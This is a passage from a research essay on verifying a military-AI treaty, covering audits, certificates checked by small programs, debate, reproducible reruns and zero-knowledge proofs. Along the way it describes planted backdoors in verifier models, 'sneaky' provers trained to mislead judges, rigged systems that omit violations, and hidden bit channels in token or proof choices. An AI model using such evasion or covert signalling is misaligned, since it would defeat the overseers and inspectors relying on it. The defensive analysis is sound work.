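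It would also need the training data and code. Help Net Security suggests that an agreement on military AI should begin by settling what the parties will share for inspection, including weights, code, training data and logs, with protections so that no nation has to hand over everything. Developers have these materials but seldom release all of them. There is also too much training data for any team of people to read. If it came to 10 trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary, to plant some of their behaviours. Software can search the data quickly, and such searches were important to the success of Anthropic's agents, but someone has to decide what to search for.

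The government would then need proof that this data and code had produced these weights, or else the rival could hand over clean data and a model it had trained on something else. Checking this means repeating at least part of the training, which is expensive for a large model. The rival could also tamper with the random choices made during training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one simple type of network, this lets a trainer plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner could detect, even with the weights and the training data. The parties would therefore want to generate the random numbers jointly.

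Audit tools are the closest to being available. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and their agent, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for training explanation models. Each government could adapt these or build its own, so it would not have to rely on a tool supplied by its rival.

The last requirement is a known miss rate. To estimate one, the parties could have engineers on each side prepare many copies of the verifier, some with planted faults and some clean, for auditors to examine without knowing which were which. By the 3/*n* rule, auditors who caught all the faults in 56 rigged copies could claim a miss rate of at most about 5 percent. The clean copies would give a false alarm rate. But a government that meant to cheat would keep its best method out of the trial, so the real miss rate could be much higher than the measured one. Nobody has published a miss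 rate for a treaty verifier, and AuditBench's lowest scores are far below the 96 percent in the example.

Researchers disagree about how far this could improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their explanations are especially well suited to audits, mainly for suggesting hypotheses that auditors then check by other means. Gurnee and colleagues think the Jacobian lens could take on a bigger role if further work established how much of a model's relevant reasoning it covers.

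Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, are more sceptical in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that interpretability does not yet provide evidence conclusive enough for AI experts everywhere to accept. They contrast this with the neutron readings from Soviet missiles, which trained experts could check against objective standards.

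The optimists could meet their goal without satisfying Fujimoto and Benz. A method that detected most problems would greatly help Anthropic find its own mistakes, but a rival that knew which problems the method missed could plant one of those. To overturn premise 3, researchers would have to show that their methods miss nothing that could change a verifier's answer, and existing tools offer no such guarantee. In a treaty, these tools could more realistically make cheating harder, because a rival would have to hide a fault from tests, searches of the training data and several ways of reading the activations, without knowing which tools the other side had built.

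## Capable systems whose answers a simple checker can confirm

A planted fault does less harm if nobody has to trust the system that contains it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a few minutes to check, because checking means looking for repeated digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes. The check is the same whether a friend, a rival or a computer filled in the grid. Treaty parties could similarly require a large AI system to attach a certificate to each answer, meaning evidence that a much simpler program or procedure can check. A rigged system would then have no valid certificate for a false answer.

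Using a simple checker to confirm a capable system's answers is a reply to premise 2, the claim that a party can trust a verifier only by inspecting its insides. The parties would still inspect the checker, but the system that finds the answers could be as large as they liked.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

The core of an operating system, the kernel, sometimes has to run code from an untrusted supplier. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the kernel's designers publish a safety policy and that each supplier attach a proof that its code satisfies the policy.

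In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user. A user's code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the code arrives, the kernel calculates from it a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that every use of memory is allowed. For code that tests the tag before writing, the statement is roughly "if the tag is not zero, writing is allowed", which follows directly from the policy. If someone deletes the test, the statement becomes "writing is allowed". The proof supplied with the original code does not prove this new statement, so the kernel rejects the code. Altered code can pass only if it still obeys the policy.

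The supplier has to find the proof, which is the hard part. Necula writes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the kernel's owner has to trust only the checker and the policy, and that the central checking algorithm fits on a couple of pages. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones written in the usual restricted language.

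Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to build the smallest useful checker of this kind. Its trusted computing base was under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system and 50,000 to 200,000 for various programs that ran Java code. At 200 lines a day, a team could read it in about two weeks. But 1,865 of the lines define what "safe" means, including a logical description of the processor, and Appel and colleagues warn that an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem. In a treaty, the equivalent of those 1,865 lines would be a definition of compliance that both governments accept.

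### Logs from solvers

A satisfiability solver is a program that looks for a way to make a list of logical conditions true at the same time. If it finds a solution, anyone can check it. If it reports that none exists, there is no solution to check, so modern solvers can also log the steps behind that result.

Suppose an operator's records imply four things about two computing clusters on a certain day:

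1. Cluster A or cluster B ran.
2. If B ran, A ran.
3. If A ran, B ran.
4. A and B did not both run.

Conditions 1 to 4 cannot all be true, and a log can prove this in two steps. Step 5 is the conclusion that A ran, which follows from conditions 1 and 2. To check it, the checker supposes that A did not run. Condition 1 then means that B ran, which breaks condition 2. Step 6 is the conclusion that the records contradict each other, which follows from step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since A ran, condition 3 means that B ran, which breaks condition 4. The logical form comes from *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026). The log lists which conditions to use and in what order, so the checker never has to search. This keeps the checker small enough for engineers to prove it correct.

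Real logs can be enormous, and checking one can take longer than solving the problem, even when the checker is simple. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) solved a century-old problem by showing that the whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no two numbers have the same colour as their sum, but the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. One colouring is enough to prove the first part, and a person could check its 6,400 sums in under two hours at one a second. The log that proves the second part is over two petabytes. Solving the problem took more than 14 years of processor time, and checking the log took about 36.

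A log of this size does not have to be stored, because the solver can send each step straight to a formally verified checker, as *Happy Ending* (2024) describes. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports checking 174 terabytes of logs this way. Checking a log of about 500 gigabytes took less than 4 gigabytes of memory. The drawback is that, without a stored log, anyone who doubts the result later has to repeat the whole calculation.

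The small checker matters because solvers make mistakes. Philipp found errors in three checkers and five solvers, including widely used solvers that reported contradictions where there were none. In his own system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, people review only the specifications, and an answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. When he planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to keep the agents to the rules failed in six places, which he then fixed.

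An early version of one checker had a correctness proof that did not cover the final lines, which print the verdict. In a test, swapping those lines made the program print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and the proof still went through. Any builder of a treaty device should worry about the equivalent mistake, such as a warhead detector that calculates correctly but has its red and green lights wired the wrong way round.

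Someone also has to translate the real question into logical conditions. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) states that the correctness of this translation cannot be formally guaranteed. Szeider's answer is to prove the translation correct as well, so people only have to judge whether the final statement means what they intended. This works in mathematics, where the original question is already precise.

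### AI-written proofs

Mathematicians increasingly use proof assistants such as Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, no matter how large or strange the program that wrote it. AI systems have become good at writing such proofs, so mathematics is the best current example of trusting an answer without trusting its source.

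In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems, without formal proofs, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish their correctness without expert review. In August it announced solutions to ten long-standing problems by an internal version of Astra and released a Lean proof of each. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript has 249 pages, and the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the 249 pages, but still has to check that each formal statement matches the claim in English. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean.

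The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions. If each family has one main result, Lean had checked about 156, and human readers still had to check the other 216. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI accepts that some results without Lean versions could contain problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the independent mathematicians who advised on the release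 have not endorsed the findings.

The kernel can also be wrong. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement, and so of any statement. Six days earlier the developers had fixed a different bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug fixed on 28 July but had a different one. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes how a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, got past both programs by exploiting two unrelated bugs.

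A government that wanted its rival to accept a false certificate would look for such bugs, and could use a capable AI system to find them. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes another independent checker, notes that these bugs are rare and tend to be in places the developers never thought to test. Using more checkers makes the attack harder, because one false proof has to get past all of them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* compares many independently written checkers on the same tests, including proofs they should reject. One of them is only 61.6 kilobytes, about 15 times the size of the program in the Apple IIe warhead detector and far smaller than any network that can read code.

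### Finding a violation and showing there is none

A treaty violation can have a certificate even when nobody has defined the violation in formal logic. If an AI system claims there is an undeclared data centre at certain coordinates, inspectors can go and look. If it claims that a job declared as translation work contains a folder of examples of attacks on foreign networks, they can ask to see the folder. Inspectors don't need to know how the system reached its claim or who trained it, because their own check will expose a false accusation.

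Compliance is harder to certify because it means there is no violation anywhere. Heule's problem is similarly lopsided. A single colouring proves that a solution exists, but the proof that none exists takes up two petabytes. That proof is possible only because the problem specifies everything in advance, with 161 numbers and five colours giving about 10^112 possible colourings. A treaty covers a whole country, and nobody has a complete list of its buildings, chips and records.

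The host can supply one in a declaration. Suppose the host in the data-centre agreement declares that it owns 20,000 AI chips, all at listed sites. Over a 30-day month, these chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. The host's log assigns each of them either to one of the month's 10,000 jobs or to idle time. A short program could confirm that the log has no gaps, that no chip is in two jobs at once, and that every job has a certificate placing it in the clearly permitted class, such as jobs that run an approved model without changing its weights. If the program accepts all this, then no listed chip did forbidden work, provided that the log is true. (Checking that the computers really ran the work in the log is a separate problem.)

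The certificate covers only the chips on the list, so a host with 5,000 more chips in an unlisted warehouse could submit a perfect log every month. The inspecting party can't prove that the declaration is complete, but a single counterexample would disprove it. A chip whose serial number is missing from the list, or a large building with an unexplained power supply, would be a certificate of violation. The parties could therefore use their most capable AI systems to search for such evidence, for example in satellite images and trade records, and keep the log check simple.

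This division of labour weakens premise 4, the claim that the most important treaty questions need verifiers that are not simple, because deciding whether to believe a result often doesn't require a complex system, even though the search does. The argument still holds for jobs outside the permitted class, where people or an AI system that gives its reasons must judge the job's purpose.

### Answers that need a judge

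The reasons for such a judgment may be too informal for a proof checker, but they can be easier to assess than to produce. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train language models to give answers that a weaker system can check. A large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and a smaller model, which I'll call the judge (the paper's "verifier"), estimated whether each solution was correct.

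Kirchner and colleagues trained the large model in two roles. They rewarded it as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the judge, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that did the same. A solution that fit the role always earned more than one that didn't, so a helpful prover earned more for a correct solution that the judge rated at 0.3 than for a wrong one rated at 0.9. They alternated between training the judge on solutions from earlier rounds and training the provers against the improved judge.

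The large model became accurate when it was rewarded only for correct answers, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to assess. The game produced solutions that were easier to check but somewhat less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Over successive rounds, the judge became harder to fool, and people got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though no person took part in the game.

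People also got worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions. This is a problem for treaties because the training that produces clear explanations also produces a model that is good at misleading inspectors, and a dishonest host would keep the misleading model. Kirchner and colleagues wanted the judge to resist provers like those it trained with, but a state could use a stronger model. Their training also needed problems with known answers, which are as scarce for this purpose as for trials of a verifier.

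In debate, a related idea that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A treaty already has two opposing sides, so the host's system could argue that a job trains a translation model, while the inspecting party's system points to a test in the code that scores the model on breaking into networks. The judge would then only have to determine whether that test exists and what it does, rather than understand the whole project.

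The evidence that debate helps weak judges reach the right answer is mixed. In their review of earlier work, Kirchner and colleagues report that Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not help human judges with limited time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who was honest only half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters trained only to be persuasive, without being told the right answers, helped both human and AI judges.

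In most of these experiments, the debaters argued over questions about a short story that they could quote, and the quotations were checked against the text. Inspecting a data centre is similar in one respect, since the inspectors have not read the secret record and a simple program can confirm that a quoted line is in it. But a story is far easier to follow than the code for a training run. A treaty judge would face debaters who know more and understand more than the judge does, and success with short stories is only modest evidence that debate would work in that case.

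### What a dishonest system could still do

If the host has tampered with the system that searches for violations, every violation it reports may be real and checkable, while it omits the host's own forbidden jobs. It could even report a few trivial breaches to build trust. Certificates don't protect against this, because an answer of "nothing found" comes with nothing to check. The kernel in Necula and Lee's scheme avoids the problem by rejecting any code that arrives without a proof. A treaty could do the same by sending every job without a valid certificate of compliance to human inspectors. Failing to report on a job would then trigger an inspection, though an honest host would also face extra inspections whenever its system failed to find a proof that existed.

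A subtler trick is to choose true evidence that misleads. Suppose a job has 400 files, of which 399 concern translation and one contains attack data. The host's system could quote from 40 of the harmless files, and a program would confirm every quotation. A valid logical proof stays valid whatever it leaves out, but one more file can overturn a conclusion drawn from ordinary evidence. The best defence is an opponent who can search all 400 files and quote the one the host left out. The host would publish a commitment to the complete set beforehand, so that it could not remove a file once the argument began.

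The inspecting party could use a similar trick against the host. High electricity use and heavy cooling could justify a visit to a building that the inspecting party wants to see for other reasons, even though it may be an aluminium plant. The visit would clear the host but still reveal the plant's operations. A yearly limit on visits would reduce the temptation, but it would also revive the dispute over the number of inspections that helped make the talks on underground tests fail in the 1960s.

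Finally, the certificate can leak secrets. A certificate that quotes the host's code reveals that code. A formal proof can leak too, because one statement usually has many valid proofs, and a rigged system can send a message by choosing among them, as Simmons's sensor could by choosing among valid signatures. If 1,000 steps of a proof could come in any order, their order could carry about 8,500 hidden bits, enough for 33 encryption keys of 256 bits.

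The parties can prevent most of this by running the checker inside the host's facility and letting out only "accepted" or "rejected". The checker then acts as an information barrier that both sides can read in full. Szeider's method suits this arrangement because it sends the certificate straight to the checker, without writing it to a disk that someone might carry away. But if there is an accusation, the inspectors also need to know where to look. Naming one job out of 10,000 reveals about 13 bits, which the host could probably accept. It would be harder to agree on how much of that job's code and data the inspectors may then read.

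## Both sides rerunning the same computation

When a large AI system reads a job's code and answers "consistent", it may give no reasons that a small program could check. The parties can still check that the answer came from the program they approved. One side runs the program, the other reruns it on the same input, and they compare the results.

In the invented data-centre agreement, the procedure could go like this:

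1. Both sides publish hashes of the verifier's weights, code and settings.
2. The host publishes a commitment to each record before the verifier reads it.
3. The host runs the verifier, which outputs its answer and a hash of some of its activations.
4. The inspecting party picks records at random and reruns the verifier on them.
5. If the answers and hashes match, the inspecting party accepts the result. If they differ, the two sides have a dispute to settle.

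Because most records are lawful, a host that replaced the verifier with a program that always answered "consistent" would usually give the right answer. The hash of the activations guards against this, because the host could not produce the right activations without running the real verifier. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, suggests hashing the last layer's activations for the last token, because they depend on nearly all of the earlier computation.

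A match shows that the agreed program produced this output from the committed record, but not that the program is trustworthy. If the program has a backdoor and a record contains the trigger, both runs will output "consistent" and the hashes will agree. Reruns therefore address the concern that the host swapped the program, but they do not establish premise 2 for the program itself.

A match also does not show that the record is true. The inspectors could check the record by rerunning some of the declared jobs. Suppose the host hides a forbidden training run behind false log entries, and the run takes up 1 percent of the site's 14.4 million chip-hours that month. If the inspectors pick 300 chip-hours at random and rerun the work logged for each, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. The host would have to save the state of every job regularly so that the inspectors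 could start partway through a job.

A host can hide extra work behind a true log entry. It might declare 1,000 chip-hours for a job that efficient code could finish in 600, and use the other 400 for something forbidden. A rerun of the declared job would still match. One option that Baker and colleagues describe is to credit each job only with the time an efficient version would need. That time is hard to estimate because chips run at anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of peak speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the code.

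### Why honest reruns can differ

Large language models often give a different answer when rerun, even if nobody has tampered with anything, because of rounding. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions changes the last digit.

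The error is larger when the numbers differ greatly in size. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. AI chips often store numbers with only two or three significant digits, which makes the error larger.

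A network adds up thousands of products to calculate each activation, and the chip divides the work among its cores. Suppose it has to add 1,000 numbers. With four cores free, it might give each core 250 numbers and then add the four subtotals. With eight free, it might give each core 125. The two methods round differently, so their totals can differ. The number of free cores depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. One person's answer can therefore change depending on how many other people send requests at the same time.

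The results also depend on the hardware. The part of Nvidia's A100 chip that multiplies matrices adds eight products at a time, in an order fixed by its circuitry, and other chips may group them differently. Software updates can change the order too. When Cankaya moved a model to a later version of Nvidia's software, its activations changed by 1 to 5 percent.

These differences matter most when two next tokens are almost equally likely. They can then change which token the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering. A treaty verifier built on such a model might answer "consistent" on one run and "investigate" on the next for the same borderline record, and a host that had altered the program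 could blame the discrepancy on rounding.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large language model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It used the setting that always chooses the most likely token, which in theory should give the same answer every time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

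Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the chip divide each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. For 1,000 numbers, that could mean always using three groups of 256 and one of 232. With the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model on one chip, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. The company had not put much effort into optimising it. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to another widely used program for running models.

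### Recording the conditions

This fix makes results match across runs on one kind of chip, but a treaty may require matching results from two different kinds. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes leaving the host's software unchanged and having the host record whatever affects the rounding.

In Cankaya's experiments with unmodified software, repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the chip model, the software versions, the weights, the way the work was split across chips, and the batch size stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models that used a routine in which cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Switching routines solved the problem for one of these models.

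Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. In one test on part of a model with four billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million numbers exactly. An inspecting party could use such a program to rerun the host's work without buying the same chips or trusting their manufacturer.

The computing required looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, would take roughly three server processors for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, and at least ten times as many once the overhead of imitating the chips is included. A sample of that size would give a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreports one request in 1,000. So far the program covers only Nvidia chips and does not handle training or "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights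 for each token. Most leading models are of this type.

Recorded rounding can also expose hidden work. If a host slips undeclared requests into a batch, the larger batch changes the rounding of the declared ones. Thinking Machines Lab's fix would remove this clue, because it makes results the same at every batch size. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the inspectors want to check. This would be unreliable for long records, because in Cankaya's tests batch size no longer affected the rounding once a model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

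### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a referee that can decide which side is wrong when two runs should match but do not, using very little computing power. Two runs that start from the same point and end differently must diverge at some first step, and the referee has to check only that step.

Suppose the host and the inspecting party each carry out the same million-step training run and get different weights. Each sends the referee 100 hashes, one for the state of the network after every 10,000 steps. The hashes agree up to step 340,000 and differ at step 350,000. Both sides rerun those 10,000 steps and send a hash for every 100 steps, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps, and one more round narrows it to a single step. The reruns add about 1 percent to each side's work.

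A single step still contains many operations, so both sides send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where they disagree. If they disagree about an input, the hashes already sent show who is lying. If they disagree only about the result, the referee does the operation itself. The biggest operations break down into pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory. Multiplying a list of numbers by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for instance, takes about 17 million multiplications, which a machine doing 1,000 a second would finish in under five hours. Both governments could therefore use a slow, simple referee that their experts had examined completely.

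An honest side always wins the dispute. This suits a treaty, because each government knows whether it has been honest. But the guarantee requires honest runs to match exactly, so Arun and colleagues also wrote software called RepOps, which adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Chips can calculate the entries of a matrix in any order, as long as they add each entry's terms from first to last.

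With RepOps, a language model with about a billion weights took 58 percent longer to run and 67 percent longer to train on an A100. A model with eight billion weights took 98 percent longer to run, and a light form of retraining took 126 percent longer. On a cheaper chip, training the smaller model took almost five times as long. The published version also works only when each side uses a single chip, but large models need many.

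### Accepting a near match

If the parties cannot reproduce results exactly, they can agree on how much difference to tolerate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind for the text a model writes. To choose each token, a model gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each score, and takes the highest total. If both sides use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers and should almost always choose the same token.

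Suppose the inspecting party's rerun gives totals of 2.40 for "Queens", 2.38 for "New" and 0.90 for "Boston". Rounding could explain the gap of 0.02 if the host's output contains "New", but not the gap of 1.50 if it contains "Boston". The test averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above an agreed threshold. Checking the text is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the chip can process all the tokens at once.

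Over 98 percent of tokens matched in honest reruns. When the host secretly ran a version of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, the test detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Comparing activations instead required only two tokens. A subtler change, storing some intermediate results in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the two sides used different chips, the differences between honest runs grew, and for one model the test missed the smallest changes, including a sampler that picked at random between the two most likely tokens one time in a hundred. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps let the test detect such changes again.

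*VeriLLM* (2025) also reports that a model's activations differed slightly between an Apple computer and an Nvidia graphics card, but that compressing the model changed them much more.

Any tolerance, like the pass mark on the Apple IIe warhead detector, leaves some room for cheating. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95 percent of a slightly altered model's tokens matched the original's. A host could therefore use a model close to the approved one if the differences stayed below the threshold. To detect a model altered only by adding a secret trigger, the inspectors would have to rerun a record that contained the trigger.

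Tolerance also allows hidden messages, much as Simmons's sensor could hide a silo's location in its choice of valid signature. Whenever two tokens are both acceptable, rigged software can output one to mean 0 or the other to mean 1. If this is possible at one position in 50, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 13,000 tokens. A host could use this to send the results of undeclared work out through a monitored network connection.

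*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studied this channel as a way to steal a model's weights. For a model with 30 billion weights, its check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. This is a good defence for a large set of weights, but not for short secrets. Half a percent of one gigabyte is 5 megabytes, enough for more than 150,000 encryption keys. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of the messages. Exact reruns would close the channel in the text, because only one output would be acceptable.

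### What a rerun exposes

Rerunning a computation requires the weights and the input. Karvonen and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot use their tests on a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Both sides in a treaty would have the verifier's weights, but its input includes records containing the host's code and data. Rerunning one of the host's own training jobs would reveal even more, because it requires the training data, the code and the resulting weights, which are nearly everything of value in the data centre.

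The inspecting party therefore cannot take the material home. The rerun has to happen on computers that the inspecting party trusts to calculate correctly and the inspected party trusts to keep its secrets. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", while Baker and colleagues propose starting with small clusters that both sides can physically guard.

Even a published hash can reveal the data behind it. If the host publishes the plain hash of a whole number of chip-hours between 1 and 10,000, the inspecting party can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the data before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it has to prove what the data were.

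### Proofs in place of reruns

Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic idea behind the warhead comparison with marbles and buckets, could let the host keep its records private. The host runs the verifier and produces a proof that running the committed weights on the committed record gives the answer the host reports. The inspecting party checks the proof without seeing the record.

Many of these proofs work by testing equations at random points. Suppose the host claims that two lists of 1,001 numbers are identical. The checker can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 1,000. Two different polynomials of that degree take the same value at no more than 1,000 points, so if the checker picks one point at random from 10^18, the chance of missing a difference is at most one in 10^15. The checker compares two values instead of 1,001 pairs. Proof systems use the same method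 to check all the multiplications and additions in a network.

Producing the proof takes most of the computation, though the amount needed is falling fast. Early in 2025, Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 or more times the computation needed to run the program, which is why they chose reruns. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with seven billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check it. *Sable* (2026) reports that a newer system needs 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM did on a larger model, partly because it ran on a faster chip. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token. A 10,000-token record would take under five minutes if the time per token stayed the same.

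*Sable* does not yet hide the weights or the input, so a host could not use it for secret records. FlashProve hides both and takes a similar amount of time per weight, but its published test covered texts of only 1,024 tokens. Proving is much slower without a graphics chip. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an ordinary processor proved 57 tokens a minute for a model with just 0.27 billion weights. At that rate, a 10,000-token record would take about three hours.

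The host can save time by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the host commits to the whole computation and then proves a random selection of the model's layers. If a host altered one layer of an 80-layer model, a check of eight layers would catch it one time in ten. Over 30 records, each with a fresh selection, the chance of catching it at least once would rise to about 96 percent. The researchers tried the method on a model with 70 billion weights, but only once.

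The main limitation of proofs, as with reruns, is that they don't show whether the program itself is trustworthy. If the weights are secret, the inspecting party knows even less about this. Proofs also require the host to run exactly the arithmetic they describe, including the rounding.

### Where the weights came from

A rerun can also show which source code a program came from. If both sides translate the same source code into machine code with the same tools and get identical files, neither can have added anything during translation. Programmers call this a reproducible build. It replaces one of Brotz's difficult functional comparisons, machine code against source, with an exact one. The tools may insert dates or folder names that make the files differ even when neither side has cheated, and developers have to remove these. The translation tool also becomes part of the trusted computing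 base, because a rigged one would put the same hidden switch into both copies.

Compressing a model's weights can also produce differences between honest copies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) compares these differences with deliberate tampering. In a common 4-bit format, anyone altering a weight must move it by at least one full rounding step, roughly 20 times the size of the honest differences, however few weights they change. The steps in a 6-bit format are less than a quarter of the size, so the gap between tampering and honest differences may be narrower.

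An auditor of a rival's model would want to repeat its training with the same data, code and random numbers, which is the equivalent of a reproducible build for the original weights. This is harder than rerunning a finished model. Some fast training routines add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, which can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common way to avoid this in one important routine takes 40 percent more arithmetic. Cankaya reports that developers of the most advanced models already prefer methods that give the same result each time. Arun and colleagues left training across many chips to future work.

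Repeating the whole training run would double the computation, so researchers have looked for checks that need less of it. In Proof-of-Learning, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals, and the checker reruns the segments in which the weights changed the most. In Proof-of-Training-Data, the checker tests whether each saved version of the model has memorised the data it had just been trained on. Arun and colleagues warn that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods.

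Sampling also catches large deceptions more reliably than small ones. If the developer trained the model on entirely different data, nearly every segment would be false, and one or two checks would reveal the deception. A rival who wanted to plant a backdoor might need to tamper with only one segment in 1,000, and ten random checks would catch the tampering about 1 percent of the time.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would hide the data, but they too can cover only samples. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proof for a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds for 512 tokens, after about half an hour of committing to the weights. At that speed, proving a run of 10 trillion tokens on one machine would take about 80,000 years. The training chips could instead sign a log of what they ran, as in Duddu and He's system, but the inspecting party would then have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

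These difficulties shrink if the two governments train the verifier together from the start. Both could run the agreed code on the agreed data, each on its own chips, and compare hashes after every segment. Because neither side's trade secrets would be involved, they could settle any mismatch with a referee like the one in *Verde*. This would rule out tampering with the training itself. The joint training and sealing proposed by Lyu and colleagues does so only if each side can check the other's calculations. Either side could still slip poisoned documents into the agreed data, and the hashes would match because both runs would produce a model with the same backdoor.

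## Separate verifiers for each side

Joint training leaves both governments dependent on one model. Each could instead rely on its own verifier. This challenges premise 1, that both parties must trust the same verifier.

In an election, rival parties send their own observers to watch the same ballots, and neither needs to trust the other's observer as long as their totals match. Similarly, the host and the inspecting party in a treaty would each bring a device to read the same secret record, and an answer would leave the building only if the two outputs were identical. A host could rig its device to answer "consistent" every time, but the inspecting party's device would answer "investigate" for a forbidden record, and the mismatch would reveal a problem. An inspecting party could rig its device to output an encryption key, but the host's device would not output the same key, so the key would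 not leave the building.

The devices still need some shared equipment to give them the same data and carry their answers. If that equipment contained a computer chip, the parties would again need a chip that both could trust.

### Sharing only glass

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to solve this by sharing only parts that carry light. The paper is a working draft, which Cankaya published partly to provoke corrections. Cankaya assumes that the host and all its companies may be colluding to run forbidden work, and that the inspecting party may be trying to steal the host's models.

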